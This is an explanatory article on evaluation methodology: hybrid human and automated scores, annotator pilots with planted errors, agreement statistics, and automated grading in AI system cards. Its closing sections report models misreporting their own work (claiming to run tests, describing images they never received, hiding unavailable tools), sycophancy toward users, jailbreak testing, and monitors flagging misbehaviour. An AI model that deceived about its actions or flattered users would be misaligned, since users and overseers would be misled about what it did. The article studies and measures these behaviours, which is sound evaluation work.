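# Hybrid human and automatic scores when annotators cannot judge one dimension

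## What a hybrid score is

Evaluations of AI systems usually score an output on several qualities, such as clarity, politeness and factual accuracy, and can combine those scores into a total to rank the systems. In a hybrid score, people judge some of the qualities, a program judges at least one, and the total combines both. This is useful when the available people can judge most of the qualities but are bad at judging one, as laypeople are likely to be at checking medical facts.

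A dimension is one quality that an evaluation scores separately, and a component is the score on that dimension before it is combined with the others. An annotator is a person who rates outputs, and an expert annotator also has training in the subject. An automated scorer is any program that scores outputs without a person judging them, from a script that counts matching words to a large language model (LLM). A model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is an automated scorer that uses a language model following written instructions.

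A score is hybrid when people judge some of its components and an automatic grader judges the rest, regardless of who does the arithmetic. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two volunteers rated responses for safety, policy adherence, usefulness, factuality and overall quality, and a formula weighted the five at 30, 30, 15, 10 and 15 percent. The total is a human score because people supplied every component. If a model grader rated factuality instead, the total would be a hybrid score with 10 percent of its nominal weight automated. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) is closer to a hybrid. Annotators split a summary into single facts and traced each to the viewpoint it came from, and a calculation turned their marks into a "human evaluation score". That is still a human score, since the software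 only counted. Some papers use "hybrid" differently. The "hybrid evaluation" in *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, combines fixed rules with a model grader and involves no annotators.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator compares two health chatbots, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators without medical training rate clarity, helpfulness and tone. The evaluator doubts that they can check medical claims, so a model grader rates factual accuracy.

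| Dimension | Rater | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Annotators | 82 | 80 |
| Helpfulness | Annotators | 78 | 77 |
| Tone | Annotators | 85 | 84 |
| Factual accuracy | Model grader | 76 | 90 |
| Average of the three human components | | 81.67 | 80.33 |
| Average of all four components | | 80.25 | 82.75 |

The evaluator publishes the last row as a "human evaluation" that B wins by 2.5 points, even though the annotators preferred A on every dimension they judged. In the four-part average, the model grader's 14-point gap adds 3.5 points to B's lead, while the three human comparisons together subtract only 1 point.

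B may still be the better chatbot. Factual accuracy should count for a lot in health advice, and if the grader is right, B deserves its higher total. But a reader who sees only the words "human evaluation" will not think to check the grader.

### Agreement, accuracy and three statistics

Agreement is how often two raters give the same answer. Accuracy is how often a rater gives the right answer, and measuring it requires a trusted label, which is a judgment good enough to count as the right answer. A trusted label can come from an expert who had time and sources, or from an error the evaluator planted. If an annotator and a model grader both accept the same 20 false answers out of 100 and judge the other 80 correctly, they agree every time but are right 80% of the time. Cases that both get wrong in the same way are shared errors, and they raise measured agreement.

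A grader can also agree with annotators on most decisions and still make errors that all run in one direction. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark of AI assistants that serve groups, a model grader matched the majority of three annotators on 88.9% of pass-or-fail decisions, slightly above the 86.3% agreement among the annotators themselves. Yet its mean score was 0.13 below theirs, and all its mistakes on criteria that deduct points were toward deducting too much. This did little harm there because the ranking of the three systems tested stayed the same. A one-sided error is more worrying in a total score whose other components do not share it.

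Raw agreement overstates how well raters agree when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building benchmarks of AI agents' behavior, a panel of model graders matched human pass-or-fail ratings 81.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.40. Most ratings were fails, so random ratings with the same pass rates would have matched about 68% of the time, and the panel gained 13 of the remaining 32 points. The human rater gave a fail in more than half of the cases the panel passed. The two annotators had a lower kappa with each other, 0.31. The same raw agreement can give a different kappa in another study. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers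 report human evaluations, Mei, Hsu and colleagues got a kappa of 0.51 from 81% agreement on their yes-or-no questions.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores a constant offset, so a scorer that gives every output ten points more than the annotators do correlates perfectly with them. It also depends heavily on what the evaluator correlates, such as individual scores or averages. For *DramaChain Bench*, a benchmark of AI-made short dramas, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model grader with annotators on the sets of still images that lay out an episode. The correlation was 0.973 across the average scores of seven image models, but 0.344 across the 429 individual sets. The grader's scores were also, on average, 0.57 points higher than the annotators' on a five-point scale.

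The standard error is how far an average would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh sample. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average over 100 conversations has a standard error of 2 points. With samples of that size, A's leads of one and two points could easily be due to chance. The chatbot example treats the averages as exact to keep the arithmetic simple.

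### Substitution and three other mixtures

The evaluator in the example replaced human scores with automatic ones for an entire dimension, so no person scored factual accuracy for either chatbot. Human and automatic scores can be combined in other ways, which raise different problems.

An evaluator can divide the items so that people rate some outputs in full and a machine rates the rest. In Mei and colleagues' survey, five researchers coded 284 papers by hand, and a language model labeled the rest of a pool of 1,891. An evaluator can also divide items by difficulty and give the hard or disputed ones to people.

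Alternatively, an annotator rates every item with AI help, such as a draft score or a list of suspected errors. The annotator gives the final rating but may have relied on the draft. *PHM-Bench* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing language models on equipment maintenance, combines this approach with a division of items between automatic and expert scoring. Experts review the automated results, judge the contested ones and adjust the scores. The suggested formula weights the automated part at 0.7 and the expert part at 0.3.

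In statistical correction, an automated scorer rates every answer, people rate a small random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the overall score by the average gap between the two on that sample. If the scorer averages 70 over 10,000 answers but scores six points higher than the annotators on the 200 they checked, the corrected average is 64. *One Assistant, Many Memories* uses a rough version, treating one automated figure as an upper bound that would fall by about a seventh after accounting for the grader's known misses.

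In each of these designs, people can rate every dimension on at least some items, so the evaluator can check the automatic scores against human ratings. Substitution prevents this check because the data contain no human ratings of factual accuracy. If the evaluator substituted an automatic score because the annotators judge accuracy badly, collecting a few ratings from the same annotators would not help much.

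### Why evaluators substitute

Human rating is slow. Shi and colleagues used 543 annotators, who took a median of 23 minutes per item and produced 17,488 sets of scores. If the median is typical, that is around 6,700 hours of work. A model grader then let them add fifteen more AI models to the benchmark at no further annotation cost, although nobody checked the scores for those models against human ratings. Researchers also use model graders for much smaller jobs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used one for 480 responses, citing the cost and time of scoring them by hand. Its author then scored 50 of them blind, all from one model in one test condition.

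Annotators sometimes judge a quality less well than an automatic measure does. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers rated how varied sets of responses were. They gave varied sets lower scores if the writing was poor, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. People also fail to notice when a model copies its training data, so Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) paired human judgment with a statistical measure in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that an automated score for second-language speech had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the reference ratings, above the range for single human raters.

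An automatic grader's advantage over human annotators varies a great deal by dimension. Shi and colleagues compared their grader with a human baseline, which was how well one annotator's rating predicts the average of the other annotators' ratings. On whether a storyboard kept the script's dialogue, the grader's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.728, against a baseline of 0.442. On whether sound and picture matched, its correlation was only 0.075, against a baseline of 0.448, so the grader's advantage on dialogue would not justify using it for both dimensions.

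A grader that predicts the annotators' average better than a single annotator does is a good substitute for a panel of annotators, but the panel's ratings can be wrong or close to noise. For audiovisual style, the grader reached 0.265 against a baseline of 0.041, but Shi and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the grader is valid, because the annotators barely agreed with one another. They dropped three other dimensions, including one on which the human baseline was near random. Worse annotators therefore make the case for replacing them look stronger, even though their ratings provide less evidence about the grader.

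### Why the label matters

Mei and colleagues call an evaluation human when people inspect and judge what a model produced. They note that researchers still consider human evaluation the gold standard for long generated text, and now also use it to check model graders. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found model graders in 46% of those from 2025, up from less than 1% before 2023. Human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a model grader against people.

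A mislabeled total distorts this check. Another team might validate a new grader on the two health chatbots. If the new grader scores their factual accuracy as the first team's model did, it will rank B first and appear to match the "human evaluation". A grader that reproduced the annotators' preferences would rank A first and appear to fail. The second team would be testing its grader partly against the first team's model, and the label would not show this.

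Clear published examples of the chatbot evaluator's mistake are hard to find. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most similar arithmetic. It tested systems that write medical meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier studies. Two human reviewers and two model graders scored ten manuscripts from each system on the same seven dimensions. The human reviewers gave the system OpenHands 77.50 and another system, meta-pipe, 68.13. But the "Overall" score, which averages the human total with the two model graders' totals, puts meta-pipe slightly ahead, at 73.50 to 73.25. One model grader caused this reversal by giving meta-pipe 86.25 and OpenHands 74.50. The other scored OpenHands slightly higher, as the human reviewers had.

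People scored all seven dimensions, so this is not substitution. The labeling is sound because Xie and colleagues call the mixed figure a composite, print the separate totals beside it, and use "human evaluation" only for the human total. The case does show that averaging can erase a nine-point human preference, and that readers can see this only when the separate totals are published.

At least one paper loosely describes a purely automated score in terms that suggest a hybrid. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) calls ChatGPT's ratings of summaries "automatic human-like evaluations" and, at one point, "human-like manual evaluation". It compares those ratings with experts' scores but does not add the two together.

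Nobody seems to have established how often papers present a total with an automated component as a human evaluation. Mei and colleagues recorded whether people and language models evaluated the same dimensions in each paper they coded by hand. This is a sensible place to start, though a paper can divide its dimensions between people and models and still label every score correctly. Mei and colleagues also found that only around half of the papers included guidelines for the annotators or justified the choice of dimensions, so readers would have difficulty spotting a mislabeled total.

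## Testing whether annotators can judge a dimension

An evaluator who suspects that annotators judge a dimension badly can test this in a small pilot with the same annotators, instructions, pay and time limits as the real evaluation. The pilot should measure both agreement and accuracy, because annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong.

### The procedure

The evaluator first plants errors. For factual accuracy, this means taking outputs that someone has already checked, changing a dose or swapping a cause and its effect in some of them, and leaving the others intact. Planted errors provide trusted labels that take little work to produce. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a study of how to check AI-written research reports, point out that the evaluator only has to confirm that the change made a sentence wrong. They modeled their planted errors on failures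 they had seen in real reports, which is sensible because annotators may catch an absurd error and miss the kind that models actually make.

The errors should vary in size. Annotators may notice advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day but miss a wrong date, so it helps to know the smallest error they usually catch. If the systems under test differ mainly in smaller errors, the annotators cannot rank them on this dimension.

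The intact outputs show how often annotators raise false alarms. In *DeepFact*, 120 of the 143 hidden test claims were false, so an annotator who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. It is better to report both the share of planted errors that annotators catch and the share of intact outputs that they wrongly flag. Both rates need a reasonable number of items. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and with 200 errors it is about 3.5. Having more people rate the same 50 outputs does little to reduce the standard error, because they all see the same errors.

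Several annotators should then rate each output independently, and each annotator should rate a few outputs twice. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 65% of people changed their rating when they rated the same item again soon afterwards. People who cannot reproduce their own ratings will not agree closely with anyone else's. Three annotators per output are enough for a rough pilot, but comparing systems reliably can take many more. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), allowing for each rater's habits raised the estimated best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset, and from 40 to 100 on a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations.

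The third step is to compute the human baseline. An evaluator who also has a candidate model grader should compare it with people on equal terms. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so a grader will appear to agree better with the average than two annotators agree with each other, even if the grader is no better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) avoids this by comparing the grader with the pooled rating, and one held-out annotator with the median of the other annotators' ratings.

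*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It leaves out each annotator in turn and estimates whether the grader or the excluded annotator better matches the others. The test requires the same annotators to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It draws panels of human ratings, replaces one rating in each with the grader's, and tests whether agreement in the mixed panels is no worse than in the all-human ones. About 100 items are often enough.

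These tests show whether a grader can replace an annotator, but not whether either is right. To check that, the evaluator has to compare the ratings with the trusted labels. In this invented pilot, three annotators without medical training check six answers from a health chatbot.

| Answer | Planted error | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Accept | Accept | Accept |
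| 2 | None | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | None | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | Dose twice the safe limit | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | Wrong drug interaction | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 6 | Antibiotics cure broken bones | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The annotators agree 100% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is 1. But they caught one of the three errors and missed the two that could hurt somebody. A grader that also accepted answers 4 and 5 would pass any test of agreement with the annotators.

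The last step is to decide whether the annotators can judge the dimension well enough. There is no general pass mark, but the two rates show how much of a real difference the annotators would detect. If annotators catch a share *c* of wrong answers and flag a share *f* of correct ones, and a system is wrong in a share *e* of its answers, they will flag *ce* + *f*(1 − *e*) of its answers. The measured gap between two systems is then the true gap multiplied by (*c* − *f*). For example, if annotators catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of correct answers, a true gap of 10 points will be measured as 4. That may be tolerable with enough answers, provided both rates are the same for both systems.

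If individual annotators are unreliable but their majority is usually right, the evaluator can add annotators. If the annotators agree but are wrong, adding more will only make the wrong answer look better supported. In that case, or if agreement and accuracy are both low, the evaluator needs to find out why the annotators fail.

### How well people catch errors

Wu and Aji ran an early test of this kind in *Style Over Substance* (2023). They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the quality of the English, and the number and seriousness of factual errors. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included the advice about ten cups of coffee as a cure for stress. For each question, they paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders,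 which gave 5,280 comparisons in total. Crowdworkers judged all of them, and 20 "expert" annotators judged a sample of 200.

They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone here starts at 1,000 and gains points by winning.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
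| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

An Elo gap of *d* points gives the higher-rated answer an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a tie counts as half a win. The crowdworkers' gap of 66 points between correct answers and those with several major errors means the correct answer would score about 59% in a direct comparison. The experts' gap of 270 points corresponds to about 83%. Neither group penalized a single minor error much. The crowdworkers also rated long answers full of major errors above short correct ones.

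An evaluator cannot assume that annotators judge a dimension just because it has its own question on the form. When Wu and Aji had people rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the crowdworkers' accuracy rating was 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. The experts' ratings for the same two groups of answers were 1040 and 787.

The experts qualified by holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They had no subject training, and the questions did not require special knowledge. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers could answer after 20 seconds, so much of the difference between the groups may come from effort. The experts' ratings are also less precise because they come from far fewer comparisons.

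More recent measurements are no more encouraging. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to mark unsupported passages in short AI-written hotel descriptions. Each worker saw ten examples, two of which were attention checks with prominent errors, such as views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed these checks, although passing earned them a bonus. Many also marked too much. In-house experts reviewed 60 marked passages and found no error in 32. A pilot that used only texts with planted errors would have missed this over-marking.

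Subject experts also struggle when the material is hard enough. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published, received AI-written reports on those questions, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests, and they knew their full pay depended on passing these tests. They correctly judged 87 of the 143 test claims (60.8%), while random guessing between supported and unsupported would get about half right.

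These studies used different tasks and errors, so their results are not evidence of a trend from 2023 to 2026. They do show that the pilot is still necessary when annotators are offered a bonus or have doctorates.

### Why annotators fail

Annotators can fail to judge a dimension for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, hiring doctors will not help if the instructions are unclear. Small variations in the pilot can help tell the causes apart.

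| Cause | Sign in the pilot | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is not in the output | Scores change when annotators see the source or several outputs together | Show them the source or the whole set |
| The annotators lack knowledge | Subject experts catch errors that others miss in the same time | Hire expert annotators |
| Checking takes too long | Annotators catch more errors when given more time | Check fewer claims and supply evidence |
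| Style misleads | The same error passes more often in confident wording | Have annotators check one fact at a time |
| The criterion is unclear | Experts disagree even with plenty of time | Rewrite the criterion and run the pilot again |

Diversity is the clearest case of missing evidence, because annotators cannot tell from a single good response whether a model gives nearly the same response every time. Similarly, *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot, because they have to recognize what is absent. In the short-drama benchmark by Shi and colleagues, annotators gave the shots of one episode between 3.23 and 4.00 out of 5 when they judged them one at a time. When they judged the same shots in sequence, they gave 1.67, because they could then see that the characters, props and actions did not match from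 shot to shot.

Lack of knowledge is harder to separate from lack of time. Huang and colleagues say that verifying one claim in a research report can take hours, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Their specialists knew the field but could not read everything behind each claim. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that time was also a problem in their much easier task. Workers who could not quickly find a detail in the hotel's description seem to have marked it as an error, and longer descriptions made this worse, even though the instructions encouraged text search.

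Supplying evidence can greatly improve annotators' accuracy. Huang and colleagues showed the specialists verdicts and supporting evidence from AI agents that had searched the literature. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first agent and to 90.9% after the third. The gain seems to have come from the evidence rather than from a second look at the claims, because in the first round the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had judged wrongly. This also suggests that assisted annotators can still make errors that the agent shares.

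Style is the most dangerous cause of error when comparing systems, because one system may sound more confident than another. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the wording was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral judges, but the direction of the crowdworkers' bias is plausible.

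The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A is wrong in 20% of its answers and sounds cautious, while system B is wrong in 30% and sounds confident. If annotators catch 80% of A's errors but only 40% of B's, and never mark a correct answer as wrong, they will report error rates of 16% for A and 12% for B, and so rank the worse system first. An evaluator can test for this by planting the same error in two versions of an answer that differ only in tone.

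Inattention does not explain the result well. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and annotators rated these below the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But the annotators also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects ratings of separate qualities. Passing an attention check therefore does not show that annotators can judge a dimension on its own.

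Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into single facts, so that its fluency has less influence on each judgment. They found that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals instead used a Likert scale, which measures how far a rater agrees with a statement, to rate factual correctness and completeness. Asking for a single rating of "this answer is accurate" encourages raters to judge by overall impression, which the evaluator needs to avoid.

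Criteria are often unclear even when the question looks simple. Elangovan and colleagues borrow the example of asking whether a picture contains a dog. Annotators may wonder whether a toy dog, a wolf, or a dog half out of the frame counts. Elangovan and colleagues suggest having experts apply the instructions independently, and revising the instructions if the experts disagree.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem in an astronomy pilot. Two human raters assigned outcome labels to 90 items and reached a kappa of only 0.17. Language models agreed with one another much better, and two leading models gave identical labels to 67 of the 90 items. The models may have agreed because they interpreted vague labels in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that their answers were right. The planned remedy is to use fewer labels,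 define them by conditions that a rater can check, and require adequate human agreement before scoring any grader against the labels.

### When annotators cannot reproduce a judgment

The benchmark by Shi and colleagues is unusually useful here because it compares people and an automated scorer on 63 dimensions. These cover six stages of production, from the storyboard to the finished drama, and fall under five headings: fidelity to the input, internal consistency, plausibility, visual quality and cinematic expression. Three annotators independently scored each of 5,569 items from 1 to 5. For any score below full marks, they had to choose a defect from a fixed list, explain it and, where possible, mark where it occurred. The automated scorer used the same scoring instructions and defect list.

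The annotators were paid professionals, and those who scored storyboards needed a background in directing or screenwriting. Still, the human baseline for the total scores averaged only 0.328 across the six stages. Even that figure may be too high, because the quality checks flagged annotators whose scores barely correlated with the others'. An evaluator who uses agreement to select annotators should not also use it as evidence that they are reliable.

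Shi and colleagues sorted selected dimensions by whether the criterion breaks down into a checklist and whether judging it requires fine perception. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the automated scorer's correlation with the annotators' average, and the second is the human baseline.

| | Breaks down into a checklist | Does not break down |
|---|---|---|
| Fine perception not needed | Fidelity to dialogue: 0.728, 0.442<br>Coverage of events: 0.497, 0.150 | Restraint in adding material: 0.110, −0.023<br>Consistency of style: 0.130, 0.131 |
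| Fine perception needed | Match of sound and picture: 0.075, 0.448<br>Smoothness of motion: 0.069, 0.208 | No dimension |

Automation worked in the top left, where the scorer had something definite to compare the storyboard with, such as the script's list of events. In the bottom left, people could see or hear defects that the scorer missed, so an evaluator should keep the annotators or improve the scorer's perception. In the top right, neither the annotators nor the scorer did well, and Shi and colleagues recommend repairing the criterion before spending more on annotators or on tuning the scorer.

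Across all 63 dimensions, the human baseline and the scorer's agreement with people correlated at 0.418. Shi and colleagues conclude that people and the scorer tend to do well on the same dimensions, and that the scorer has nothing to align with on a dimension people cannot reproduce. But part of this correlation must arise because they measured the scorer against the average of the same annotators. Noisy annotators therefore lower both numbers, even if the scorer is excellent.

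The lesson also applies to restraint in adding material. The human baseline was slightly below zero, and no external standard defines how much added material is too much in a storyboard. A scorer could rate this dimension with perfect consistency and still not measure anything people had agreed on.

Coverage of events also has a low baseline, 0.150, but the scorer's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.497. This is possible because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. If each pair of annotators correlates at *ρ*, one annotator will correlate with the average of the other two at *ρ* / √((1 + *ρ*)/2), so a baseline of 0.150 implies a *ρ* of about 0.11. The share of the variation in a three-person average that the annotators have in common is then 3*ρ* / (1 + 2*ρ*), or about 0.27. If the annotators' remaining errors are independent, the highest correlation any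 scorer could be expected to reach is the square root of that share, about 0.52, which is close to the scorer's 0.497.

So the annotators' average contained some usable information about events, even though no single annotator was reliable. This argument holds only if the baseline is clearly above zero. The baseline for audiovisual style is 0.041, with a standard error of about 0.04 on roughly 530 storyboards, so the argument does not apply there.

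The same pattern appears more broadly. On the 12 dimensions of fidelity to the input, where the scorer could check the output against a script or a reference picture, its average correlation was 0.423, compared with a human baseline of 0.316. On the four dimensions of visual quality, its average was 0.121, compared with a human baseline of 0.207. Having a script or reference to check against seems to affect the scorer's correlation at least as much as human agreement does.

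Factual claims can also be checked against an outside answer, at least when the evidence exists and somebody can find it. In the first round of the *DeepFact* study, Huang and colleagues used planted errors to score both the AI agent and the unassisted specialists against the truth. The agent was right on 104 of the 143 test claims, compared with 87 for the specialists. It ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long overtaken. If the agent had been scored only on its agreement with the specialists, it would have lost credit whenever it was right and they were wrong.

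Even if annotators cannot reliably judge the health chatbots' factual accuracy, a model grader might still be able to. To test this, the evaluator could plant medical errors, have a doctor confirm them, and measure how many the grader catches. If annotators could not judge a dimension like "appropriate restraint", the evaluator would have to either define it well enough for someone to plant a violation or leave it out of the total.

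## Which dimensions of safety evaluations are scored automatically

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. The tests cover several qualities that most annotators would judge badly, such as whether a claim is true, whether a model has misreported its own work, or whether a virology answer is correct. Developers now automate much of this scoring.

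None of the evaluations below repeats the invented health-chatbot evaluator's mistake of calling a model grader's score a human evaluation. Some name the grader, while others report a rate without identifying its source. People often do something other than grade the model. Users flag errors that become test cases, participants have conversations that may change their opinions, and experts take the same test as the model. An expert's result printed beside a model's score therefore does not mean that an expert scored the model.

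### Factual accuracy

An annotator who checks a chatbot's answer has to find a source for every claim, and the pilots described earlier suggest that even specialists miss many errors when time is short. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access checked the factual claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. This rate was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, than for the older model o3. The *System Card* discloses that the grader is a model and reports that people agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked.

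On prompts from two public benchmarks, o3 graded the answers. It first listed the factual claims in each answer. Another instance of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. But o3 was also one of the models under test, and a model that makes a false claim may also mark it true when grading its own answer. Any such bias would have made o3 look more accurate, so it cannot explain why gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

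By September 2026, OpenAI was using a different test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test cases are conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Repetition is easier to score because the scorer only has to look for one known mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, but does not say in that section of the card who or what found the errors.

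The choice of conversations may also favor the newer model. If some of the flagged errors came from Sol's users, the test includes cases chosen because Sol failed them, which even a perfect grader could not correct for. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, but the warning does not cover the comparison between models.

The closest real counterpart to the health chatbots' accuracy score is HealthBench, a public test that gives answers points for meeting the criteria in a rubric. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.6 Terra beat Astra 58.7 to 56.9. Afterwards, Astra led 58.3 to 57.0 and had moved from third to first among five models. OpenAI publishes both scores and the average answer length,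 so readers can judge the adjustment. It also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs.

### Breach of content policy

An annotator must know the developer's rules in detail to decide whether an answer breaks a content policy. They may also have to read a long conversation, since a user's harmful intent can become clear only over several messages. OpenAI says it used language models to grade GPT-5's answers. An answer passes its "not_unsafe" metric if the grader finds no violation, even if the answer is unhelpful.

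The metric ignores how serious a violation is. The faster version of GPT-5, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than GPT-4o in the category "sexual/exploitative". OpenAI researchers read the outputs and concluded that they broke the policy but were low in severity. It makes sense to have a program score every output and people read the surprising results. However, people who read only the failures can find the grader's false alarms but not the violations it missed.

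OpenAI also uses its disallowed-content graders to score answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, according to its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2. gpt-5.2-instant scored lower than its predecessor, and OpenAI traced some of the apparent errors to problems with the graders. Because a grader that applies a policy incorrectly can make the same error in both the disallowed-content and jailbreak tests, good results on both do not independently confirm that a model is safe.

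For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", which counts the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI warns that its policies and graders change over time, so readers generally should not compare scores from different cards. Its table for Astra also includes older models, which is the right way to compare them if the same grader scored them all. But OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the older models may again be at a disadvantage.

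### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. An annotator who sees one answer cannot tell whether the model would also have agreed with a user who held the opposite opinion. If the annotator shares the user's opinion, the agreement may look correct.

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI does not say who or what assigned the scores, but the scorer was probably automated, since training requires rewards for far more responses than people could easily rate.

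If the same scorer supplied both the reward and the test result, the low scores are weak evidence of low sycophancy. The model may have learned to avoid whatever the scorer penalizes, such as lavish praise, while still agreeing too readily in other ways. OpenAI also checked a random sample of real responses from gpt-5-main and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with 64% on the fixed set. The improvement therefore extended beyond the test conversations, but the model could still have learned to avoid only what the scorer penalizes. A more direct test would present the same question from users with opposite opinions and compare the answers.

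OpenAI treats emotional dependence on a chatbot as a related problem, and for GPT-5 it was asking clinicians for feedback on its definitions and methods. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and that undesirable responses fell by 65–80%. That the experts helped improve the model does not mean that they scored its responses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran long conversations with simulated users and reported the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies.

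### Deception about the model's own actions

A model deceives in this sense when it misrepresents its reasoning or actions, for example by saying it ran a test when it did not. The final message usually looks the same either way, so an annotator needs the log of the model's actions and enough technical knowledge to follow it.

The evaluator can make the judgment much easier by deliberately adding an obstacle to the task. When testing GPT-5, OpenAI disabled browsing tools, removed the images from questions about charts, and set coding tasks that the model could not complete. If a model describes a chart it never received, the scorer can tell that the description is made up without knowing anything about the chart. OpenAI calls the results deception rates.

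| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Broken browsing tool | 11% | 61% |
| Missing image | 9% | 87% |

The rates are the percentages of responses "classified as deceptive", but OpenAI does not say what classified them. OpenAI had also trained gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks, rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do them, so it may be less honest about kinds of obstacles it has not encountered.

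OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-6 Astra. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI again doesn't say who or what scored the tests. The next release seems to have partly reversed this improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section called "Blocker Deception" that, judging by its name, covers this problem.

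OpenAI also discloses that it uses an automated monitor to look for deception and other kinds of misbehavior. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both Astra and Sol continue each from the same point. The monitor classified every continuation by type and severity, from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 and Sol 73 times, and it flagged neither model at severity 4.

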